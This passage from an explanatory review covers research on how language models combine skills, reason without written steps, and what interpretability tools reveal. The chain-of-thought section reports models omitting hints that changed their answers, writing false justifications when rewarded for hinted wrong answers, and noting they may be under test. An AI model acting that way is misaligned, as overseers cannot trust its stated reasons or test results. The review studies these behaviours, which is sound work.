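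A new combination of skills may still consist mostly of familiar material. For example, a model could take a familiar passage that shows four of the skills and add a fifth. This would be a modest kind of composition, but it would get the same score on the test as a passage built from five separate parts.

Models can also be trained on examples of combined skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on Skill-Mix texts that combined up to three skills, then tested them on combinations of four and five skills and on skills left out of the training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, cite it as a demonstration that small models can learn to combine skills and apply that ability more widely. If so, a good Skill-Mix score doesn't show that a model learned to combine skills without being trained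 to.

### Small models and invented letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on puzzles that transform four-letter strings using two operations. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves the last letter to the front, so LAMP becomes PLAM. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one.

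The model was right every time on pairs of operations it had practised. The researchers then trained it on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, which was to move the last letter to the front twice (LAMP becomes PLAM, then MPLA). It always wrote the intermediate string correctly, but its final answer was right only 0.01% of the time.

A model trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other always gave the right final answer but always got the written step wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could apply them in the order it had practised and still produce the right string. Its correct answers were therefore no evidence that it had followed the instructions.

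Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with strings of two, three, five or six letters, and a model trained on problems with two operations could not solve those with one or three. Inserting stray tokens into the question also lowered accuracy, especially when they were near the letters or the names of the operations. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and fails when a problem differs even slightly from them.

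This conclusion is too broad for the experiment. The standard model had four layers and was trained only on these puzzles. In its training, whenever the first step was to move the last letter to the front, the next step was to replace the letters. Every example therefore fitted both the rule "carry out whichever operation comes next" and the rule "after moving a letter, replace the letters", so the training didn't favour the first rule over the second. Ordinary training text contains instructions for thousands of operations in many orders. The researchers got similar results with models of other sizes, but changing a model's size doesn't make its training more varied.

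They also found that fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the new kind of problem quickly taught the model to solve it. If that is a share of the full set of 456,976 strings, it amounts to about 70 examples. They describe this as a patch, not true generalisation, but a model that had merely stored its training examples could not apply so few new ones to hundreds of thousands of other strings. The experiment shows that such models need varied practice to combine skills, which is a narrower finding than the claim that their reasoning is a mirage.

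### Skills that work only separately

Broad training does not remove the difficulty entirely. Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models, from the first Llama to Llama 3.3 and two models derived from DeepSeek. They put examples of invented operations in the prompt, then asked the models to apply two of them together to a new pair of words. A star before the pair meant replacing each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after it meant swapping the words.

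Examples combining both operations improved the models' accuracy, while examples of each operation alone usually lowered it. For Llama 13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation alone rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one operation, and more examples of that operation made this mistake more likely. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each single-operation example as a two-step solution with a step missing. The models could evidently perform the operations, and part of their trouble was recognising which step an example illustrated.

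*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models that had learned each skill well. The researchers kept the models' weights fixed and trained short blocks of input numbers, each of which made a model carry out one operation. One block made the model move the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328.

Across seven combinations of model and task, average accuracy was at most 7.6% when the model received two blocks and had to apply both operations in a single call. Average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100% when the model wrote the first result and then received it as the input to a second call.

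The researchers then retrained each skill alongside particular partners on two of the models, and median accuracy on these pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when they replaced the partners with newly learned blocks for the same operations, although every replacement worked well alone. The skills had apparently adapted to particular blocks rather than to the operations those blocks represented.

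Storing a skill this way is unusual, as most of a language model's abilities are in its weights. The skills did combine well with operations that the models had learned in earlier training and encountered again while learning the new skill. The low figures are therefore evidence about adding separately made parts to a model, and weaker evidence about skills that a model learned together from a large body of text.

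### What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, so it matters whether this training can teach a model to combine skills in new ways or only to use combinations it already has. Yuan and others reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the models in that study learned to nest functions that transform text strings, so that the output of one became the input to another.

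*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives reinforcement learning a smaller role. Its experiments used arithmetic with eleven numbers, in which counting returns to 0 after 10, and gave the numbers unfamiliar names. Some problems required finding the result from the starting number, and others required finding the starting number from the result.

Suppose that adding 3 to an unknown number and multiplying the total by 4 gives 9 in arithmetic modulo 11, where each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. A solver working forward writes the equation 4(x + 3) = 9 and then solves it. A solver working backward starts with 9 and first undoes the multiplication by multiplying by 3, which works because 4 × 3 is 12, and 12 counts as 1. This turns 9 into 27, which counts as 5, and subtracting 3 leaves 2.

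The researchers taught a small Qwen model a forward method, a backward method, or both on problems with two to five operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine. On the longer problems, the model taught only the forward method then scored about 60%, the one taught only the backward method about 50%, and the one taught both at least 95%. Before reinforcement learning, the model taught both had used one or the other more or less at random. The rewards trained it to use the method that suited each problem.

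The model developed no new method during reinforcement learning. It got better at carrying out long chains of operations, but it had already seen shorter ones, and it generalised only when rewarded on problems harder than the earlier ones. The experiment taught only two methods and rewarded only problems that those methods could solve, so the model had little need for a third. The experiment can't rule out that a larger model trained on more varied problems could develop a new method through reinforcement learning.

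In one study, He and colleagues examined whether rewarding a model for separate skills is enough to teach it to combine them. In one task, the model edits a list. The simple version asks for a single edit, such as inserting a 4 before the last number of 1, 2, 3, giving 1, 2, 4, 3. In the combined version, the model must then delete the first number and insert a 5 after the 2, giving 2, 5, 4, 3. They trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model only on single edits and another only on sequences of edits, with problems of length 5 to 10, and tested both on problems of length up to 30.

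The copy trained on single edits got better at them but improved little on sequences, while the copy trained on sequences improved on both. The difference grew when the model had to alternate between inserting and deleting, and was largest in a task where several separate results had to be joined at the end. On that task, all versions performed each step almost perfectly, but the success rate of the one trained on single steps fell to near zero on whole problems as they grew longer.

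This is partly because a single early error spoils everything after it, and partly because sequences lead to lists that a model practising single edits may never see. However, the copy trained on sequences also got more practice at editing, because both copies trained for the same number of steps and each sequence contains many edits. The extra practice may explain some of that copy's improvement, but it hardly explains the collapse in a task whose single steps were already almost perfect.

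The three studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. In the study by He and colleagues, performance on composed tasks improved when training rewarded composed tasks, and in *Select and Improve* it improved in a model that had already learned chains. On this evidence, a developer who rewards a model for correct paragraphs has little reason to expect a well-argued essay.

### Joining two facts without writing the first

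The models in all three reinforcement learning studies could write out their steps. Latent reasoning means reasoning inside the network, with no steps written out. Multi-hop questions test it well because the model has to find an intermediate fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented facts that no model could already know. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question that requires both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so the models could learn to combine them. They held out these questions for the other 243 pairs.

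The models learned the separate facts and answered most new questions that combined two of them when they could write the intermediate name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. However, Llama answered some of these questions correctly without writing any steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when the researchers put both in the prompt.

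Llama also succeeded sometimes when only one of the two facts was invented. The researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Llama could already name Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could give the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in very roughly a third of the cases where it could have. The invented person had never appeared with the answer, so copying is a very unlikely explanation.

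Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of the training text by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The text gave separate facts about everyone. For only some people, it also included statements that combined these facts, such as a friend's birthday given without the friend's name.

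With the best mixture of formats, a GPT-2 model answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from the first group correctly, after fine-tuning on similar questions about others in that group. For the second group, accuracy never rose above 2%, even when the model knew 97% of the separate facts. The model failed at three-hop questions about both groups. Its 76% accuracy may reflect recall more than an ability to combine facts, because the training text had contained statements joining facts about those people. The researchers also suspect that the models learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable method.

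Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in joined contexts during training before it can reason about them in this way. The Scala experiment suggests a narrower condition, that it may be enough for the model to know the middle item in the chain well. The fictional programmer had never appeared in a joined statement, but Scala had presumably appeared in many, as something people use, choose and write about. In the biographies, neither the person in the question nor the friend had appeared in a joined statement.

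### A test without shortcuts

A model can answer some two-step questions about real people without retrieving the intermediate fact. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born might answer correctly because her name often appears near "United States", without retrieving the year.

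Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test allowed such shortcuts. For their own test, SOCRATES, they searched about 4.8 billion public documents and removed every question whose starting name and answer appeared together in any of them. They also removed questions with answers a model could guess from part of the wording, which left 7,232 questions. They then counted how often a model that knew both facts answered correctly without writing out the intermediate answer.

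The best of 41 models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the middle fact was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. A question of the first kind might ask for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. The 80% figure comes from only 166 of the 7,232 questions. The middle fact is a year in 6,975 of them, so an overall average would be low.

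The reason for the difference is uncertain. A year is linked to far more events and people than a country is to anthems, and Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that joining is harder for relations with many possible values, though the proof covers only single-layer networks. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones without written steps, but when the steps were written out, accuracy rose clearly with size and varied much less across question types.

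### Depth, and why writing helps

A network processes each token through its layers in a fixed order, which limits how many facts it can combine before it has to answer. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the network has to retrieve the spouse, "Hay", and then use that name to retrieve the birthplace, "Showing". If it stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, it finds Hay only after it has passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace.

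If each fact were stored in one random place, two facts would be in the right order half the time, three a sixth of the time, and four 1/24 of the time. Networks may store a fact in several places, which improves these odds. But each lookup takes at least one layer and depends on the previous lookup. Theoretical work accordingly finds that the number of layers a network needs grows with the number of hops. In experiments by Yao and others that Karmim and colleagues cite, the training data needed to learn such questions rose exponentially with the number of hops.

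Writing out a step relaxes the limit, as in the game with red and blue cards, because the model starts again at the first layer for each new token. After writing "Hay", the model can use the whole network to find where Hay was born. A chain of ten facts needs ten passes of ordinary depth instead of one pass deep enough for all ten lookups. This also explains the result with the digit operations, where the model failed in one call but succeeded with the same skills over two calls.

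Models face obstacles besides depth and order. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to learn the first kind of fact in its early layers and the second kind in later ones, and it still could not combine them. They suspect that the network represents a name differently when it is the answer to one lookup than when it is the starting point of the next. Writing the name out would solve that problem too, because the model would then read its own output as input.

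Newer models can combine more facts without writing them out. In Ryan Greenblatt's tests of models available in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in an informal trial with 24 newly written puzzles and questions. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported that they used no reasoning tokens.

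Four of the questions ended with the same three steps: find the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions differed in how many facts the model needed to identify the airport.

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
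| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra can surely state where Einstein was born, yet adding that fact to the chain reduced its accuracy from 62% to 20%. The length of the chain seems to have been more of a problem than missing knowledge. Astra reportedly runs its calculation through some of the same layers more than once, which would let a later pass use a fact stored early in the network. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a generally more capable model. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

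Nobody screened these questions for shortcuts, as Yang and colleagues did with theirs. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might guess the right surname from the word "inventor" without using the river. Sol's scores near zero suggest that this guess is not easy, but a fairer test would include rivers that lead to several different inventors.

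## How answers are produced inside the model, and whether written reasoning reports it

When GPT-6 Astra got from Belgrade to a chemical element without writing any steps, the intermediate facts were presumably somewhere in its network. Outsiders can't look inside Astra, but they can examine models with public weights, and companies can examine their own models.

### Reading a network and changing it

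A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The numbers it computes from a particular prompt are called activations. At every token position, the network keeps a long list of activations, and each layer adds to the values in it. Attention heads make some of these additions by copying information from earlier positions. A head can match on one thing and copy another. For example, it might find an earlier occurrence of the same word but copy only that word's place in the line.

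Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether, for example, a passage is in Spanish. If the probe is nearly always right, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can remove some activations (ablation) or replace them with activations from another prompt (patching). If the answer changes, and similar changes elsewhere in the network don't have the same effect, those activations probably helped produce the original answer.

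### From words to variables and back

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to two simple abstract rules. In an ABA pattern, the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern, it repeats the second. Llama 3 70B received two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third one, all made of randomly chosen words. It completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

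Suppose the examples are "lamp fish lamp" and "cork moon cork", followed by "tent salt". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "tent". The words are unrelated, so the model can't get the answer from associations between them.

The first stage happens in early layers, in what the researchers call symbol abstraction heads. At the second "lamp", these heads match the word with the first "lamp" and copy mainly its place in the example, with little information about the word itself. They do the same at the second "cork". Both positions now carry a label that means roughly "same as the first item", which is the variable A.

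In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next word, they attend to the last item of each complete example. Because both items carry the label A, the heads predict that the next item will also be an A, but the network does not yet have a word for that variable.

Retrieval heads in later layers turn the variable back into a word. They match the predicted A to the item with that role in the incomplete example, "tent", and copy it to the output.

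To test this account, the researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts. The partner of the prompt above would be "fish lamp lamp", "moon cork cork" and "salt tent", which follows the ABB pattern and also has the answer "tent". The third words are the same in both prompts, but they are A's in the first and B's in the second. If the heads at those positions carry words, patching their activations from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If they carry labels, the patch should make the model treat the first prompt as ABB and favour "salt". The model did shift towards "salt". Since that is the right answer to neither prompt, the patch can't have simply copied over the second prompt's answer.

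The researchers also removed the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after nearly all the heads were gone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of head are both necessary and sufficient for the task. The evidence that they are necessary is strong. Patching is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, because the rest of the network kept running and may have contributed to the answer.

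The labels also kept some information about the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. This may be one reason models reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same. The study is good evidence that models do more than repeat stored text, because these random triples are very unlikely to have appeared in training. However, patterns like "lamp fish lamp" are common in ordinary text, so the model was applying a familiar rule to new words.

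### The same score from different mechanisms

A model can also solve such patterns in other ways. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the Llama study, trained small networks from scratch on similar problems. The networks developed heads like those in the first stage, but not like those in the other two. Instead, their later layers used the rule to transform the activations for the two words of the incomplete example until the right word was in the part that determines the output.

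To measure how much a network relied on abstract labels, the researchers replaced the average activations for an A with those for a B, or the reverse, and counted how often the network switched to the answer the other rule would give. Networks trained on 200 examples almost never switched, and networks trained on 100,000 always did. A larger vocabulary and more rules had a similar effect.

In one experiment, the researchers gave some words a fixed role in training, so that "lamp", for example, might appear only as an A. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping the labels hardly ever changed their answers. The networks seem to have learned which words tend to be A's. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those trained with larger vocabularies did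 well.

An ordinary test would have given all these networks about the same score, so the result supports using altered tests. It also suggests why varied training text matters, since shortcuts based on particular words fail when the words keep changing. The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the standard design that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the networks still developed abstract labels.

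### Analogies inside models

Matching repeated words is a very small part of drawing an analogy. To compare the solar system with the atom, the solver has to work out that the nucleus corresponds to the sun, even though the words are different.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied this step using two sets of invented items with the same pattern of relations. A one-layer network first learned the separate facts, then learned to join two facts within a set, and only later learned to match items across the sets. By that time, its representations of the two sets had lined up, so that adding roughly the same list of numbers to the representation of any item in one set gave that of its counterpart in the other. If the sets were the solar system and the atom, the same addition would turn the sun into the nucleus and a planet into an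 electron. The researchers report a similar alignment in existing language models, where it develops from one layer to the next.

Their task was easier than finding most real analogies, because the training data normally included 90% of the correspondences and the network only had to supply the rest. When the researchers withheld 90% instead, the network failed. Someone looking for an analogy usually has to find nearly all the correspondences without help.

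Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. From about the middle layers onwards, the relations between the representations of different concepts stayed much the same, and with enough examples in the prompt, the choice of examples made little difference. The researchers conclude from patching and ablation that the models use this shared structure to answer.

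### Relations that a model represents but fails to use

GPT-4 sometimes described the right analogy between two stories and then chose the wrong answer, and something similar can happen inside a network. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, gave open models prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies where the model could give both facts when asked directly. They also dropped any that it could complete without seeing the first pair, since it might have answered from an association between *1984* and Orwell alone.

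When the models answered correctly, the relation "author of" was usually readable in the middle and upper layers. When they answered incorrectly, the relation was often missing, although the facts about each person and book were still there. Many failures therefore began when the model failed to work out the relation.

Other failures occurred at a later stage. When the researchers replaced the first pair in failed analogies with a pair that had worked elsewhere, the outcome changed in up to 38.4% of cases. They then patched activations at linking positions, such as the word "as", to help the relation reach the second pair. This corrected up to 38.1% of the remaining failures, which is good evidence that some of these models had represented the relation but had not applied it. People tend to have trouble finding the relation, but usually apply it easily once they have found it.

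The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and both percentages are the highest the researchers obtained. Even if both came from the same model, about 38% of its failures would remain unexplained.

A probe can make this gap look much larger than it is. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small Llama 3 models could find lines in Augustine's sermons that are parallel in form, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". A probe that read the models' activations scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the candidate lines. The models scored 0.17 to 0.18 when asked to rank the lines.

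The probe may have picked up little more than the position of the lines, so its score is weak evidence that the models recognised parallels they couldn't express. Parallel lines tend to be close together, and a ranking based only on the distance between lines scored 0.98. The researchers had deliberately removed this clue from the prompts by shuffling the candidates. On stories that illustrate the same proverb, the probe and the prompted models both scored about 0.35, so there was no gap to explain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 on the stories when prompted. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is much better evidence of unused knowledge, because it corrected the answers by changing the activations.

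### Unspoken steps and planned rhymes

Anthropic's researchers can make such changes in the company's own commercial models. In July 2026 the company published work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a tool for finding words that a model is in a position to use, whether or not it ever writes them. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. For each layer, the researchers calculated

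J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at one position in that layer, and h_final is the list in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Each entry in J measures how much a small change in one number of h would change one number of h_final. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes most of the effects specific to any single prompt. Because the last layer determines the next token, J gives a pattern of activations for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers can check how strongly each pattern is present.

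One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The researchers used the lens on the model's middle layers and found "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The model had evidently used the unstated animal to find the number of legs.

In 50 two-step questions of this kind, such an exchange put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An exchange could also work simply because the pattern for "spider" contained a little of the pattern for "8". To check this, the researchers exchanged the answers themselves. This took effect later in the network than exchanging the intermediate facts, as one would expect if the model finds the animal first. The remaining 30% of trials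 with Sonnet and Opus are hard to interpret, because the model may have reached those answers by another route or the lens may have captured the intermediate fact badly.

The lens shows more intermediate results in longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 had to complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, the lens ranked 21 highest at one layer, 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the final layer. This fits the earlier explanation of why a network can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it has to answer.

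The same method showed planning in verse. Sonnet 4.5 was given the line "The soldier marched into the night" and had to complete the couplet. Before it wrote any of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the line ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, so the planned last word had influenced the words leading up to it.

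A model can therefore choose each word by its probability and still plan ahead. But in this example it planned only a single word, one short line ahead. To write a story in which a missing plug sinks a boat, a writer must keep track of causes over many pages, and the couplet is little evidence that a model does that internally.

### The "global workspace"

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory about the brain. It holds that many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes available for report and deliberate thought when it enters a shared space that many of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns they found with their lens have a similar role in Claude.

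Their clearest evidence comes from passages in Spanish. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was present in both kinds of task, but only the answers to questions depended on it, which a probe alone could not have shown.

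The model could also use the same pattern to answer different questions. In prompts about France, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 replacements made the expected answer rank first, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. The method worked best for countries and worst for number words.

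The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. It did much worse at completing analogies, answering multi-hop questions, summarising and writing sonnets, and fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

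This result suggests that essays, analogies, reasoning and stories may share something inside a model. But the same ablation damaged translation and the recall of trivia, which usually require much less composition. In a separate test, ablation over a narrower range of layers reduced the quality of stories only slightly. The workspace therefore seems useful for many kinds of open-ended answer, and the tasks that depend on it aren't simply those that require composition rather than recall.

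Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete. The standard lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss a plot, an objection or even a name made up of several tokens. They also acknowledge that the resemblance to the brain is partial. In the theory, information circulates in loops between brain regions, while in Claude it passes through the layers once for each token. The researchers take no position on whether a model has subjective experience, and their experiments don't measure it.

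Anthropic developed the tool, chose the tests and owns the models, so independent checks are important. It invited outside commentary, including from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the Anthropic report changed during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the work, but it isn't a replication. Lens results for open models are available online, which makes it easier for others to attempt a replication.

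### Whether the chain of thought is faithful

A model can calculate one thing while writing another. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". A chain of thought might likewise leave out part of the computation that produces the answer. Its faithfulness is the extent to which it reports that computation.

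Written steps often help produce the answer. Suppressing the workspace hurt Sonnet 4.5's results on math word problems far less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text held the intermediate results. But written steps can contribute to an answer and still omit the main reason for it.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what produced its answer, researchers usually add something to the prompt that could sway the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what would most help a plant in a dark cellar, and the model chooses a lamp. When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a blanket, the model chooses the blanket and writes that cellars are cold and roots need warmth. Its explanation omits the professor's opinion, even though that opinion changed the answer.

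Researchers at Anthropic ran such an experiment in April 2025. According to Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints. This is more serious than leaving out the hint, because a reader who checks the justification is not checking the real reason for the choice.

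The percentages apply only to hints that changed an answer. They don't mean that 75% of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote was untrue, or that it would leave out steps in a long calculation as often. A model can give the answer a professor's hint suggested without mentioning the hint, but it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing the steps.

### Whether silence about a hint is a good test

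Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network's calculation involves a huge number of activations, so any explanation in words must leave most of it out. They repeated the hint experiment with three small open models and found that at least 80% of the explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, then examined those explanations with other methods.

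In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations that had failed the hint test, and in one setting it changed for 60%. Another method was to make the model unlearn individual steps. For one model, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer. This standard is lenient, because one such step was enough for the whole explanation to count as faithful.

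The most informative method separates two ways in which a hint can act. It might influence the answer directly, or it might change the written reasoning, which then influences the answer. To separate them, the researchers combined prompts and chains that did not belong together:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

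Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, the old chain is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the reasoning it wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer is "blanket", and p is 5% with no hint and the old chain, which is about light. If adding only the hint raises p to 30%, the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If replacing only the old chain with the new one, which is about warmth, raises p from 5% to 40%, the indirect effect is 35 points.

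With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The written reasoning was therefore not just an irrelevant explanation added after the model had settled on an answer. When the hint was instead a label in the prompt's metadata that revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

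These results show that the paragraph about warmth helped to produce the answer. They don't show that it tells readers why the model started to think about warmth, which is what the hint test checks. The model did so because a professor had recommended the blanket, and readers need to know this if the professor is wrong. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the written steps irrelevant, but the omission is still a failure to report a cause.

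Another of their arguments is weaker. They had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of explanations would mention the hint. For one model, this chance was close to 90% with 16 explanations, which they take as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But a model with an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation would also mention it at least once in 16 explanations about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Most users read one explanation, so they would see the hint mentioned about one time in eight.

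Deciding whether an explanation mentions a hint can also be hard. The researchers used a language model to judge this, and it missed 69% of the explanations that mentioned the hint. Their conclusions held when they repeated two of the tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's wording.

The researchers also tested two larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen3 32B. The share of explanations that failed to mention the hint was still high, though it fell to 65% in one setting. When the researchers took reasoning written with a metadata hint and gave it to Qwen without the hint, it made the hinted answer less likely. In those cases the hint probably acted outside the written reasoning, so the explanation was a poor guide to why the model chose its answer.

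A user who suspects that a remark in the prompt swayed an answer can run a simple version of this experiment by deleting the remark and asking again in several new conversations. If the answer changes consistently, the remark influenced it, even if the model's explanation doesn't mention the remark.

Exame reports that in November 2026 OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These figures may be too low, because they count only suspicions the models wrote down, and Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found "fake" and "fictional" among a model's activations during safety tests. When one model checks another's conduct, reading the other's full reasoning can help or mislead the checker.

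## Effects on readers and writers

A model's argument can change a reader's mind whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. To study this effect, and what happens to people who let a model do their writing, researchers usually assign people at random to talk to a model or write with one, then measure their opinions, donations or knowledge. Blind comparisons don't measure either effect.

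### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which left less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

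Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or a model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to argue from facts and evidence. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

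The table gives each group's effect in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
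| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament performers and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the models. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the ten positions themselves. Even so, among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

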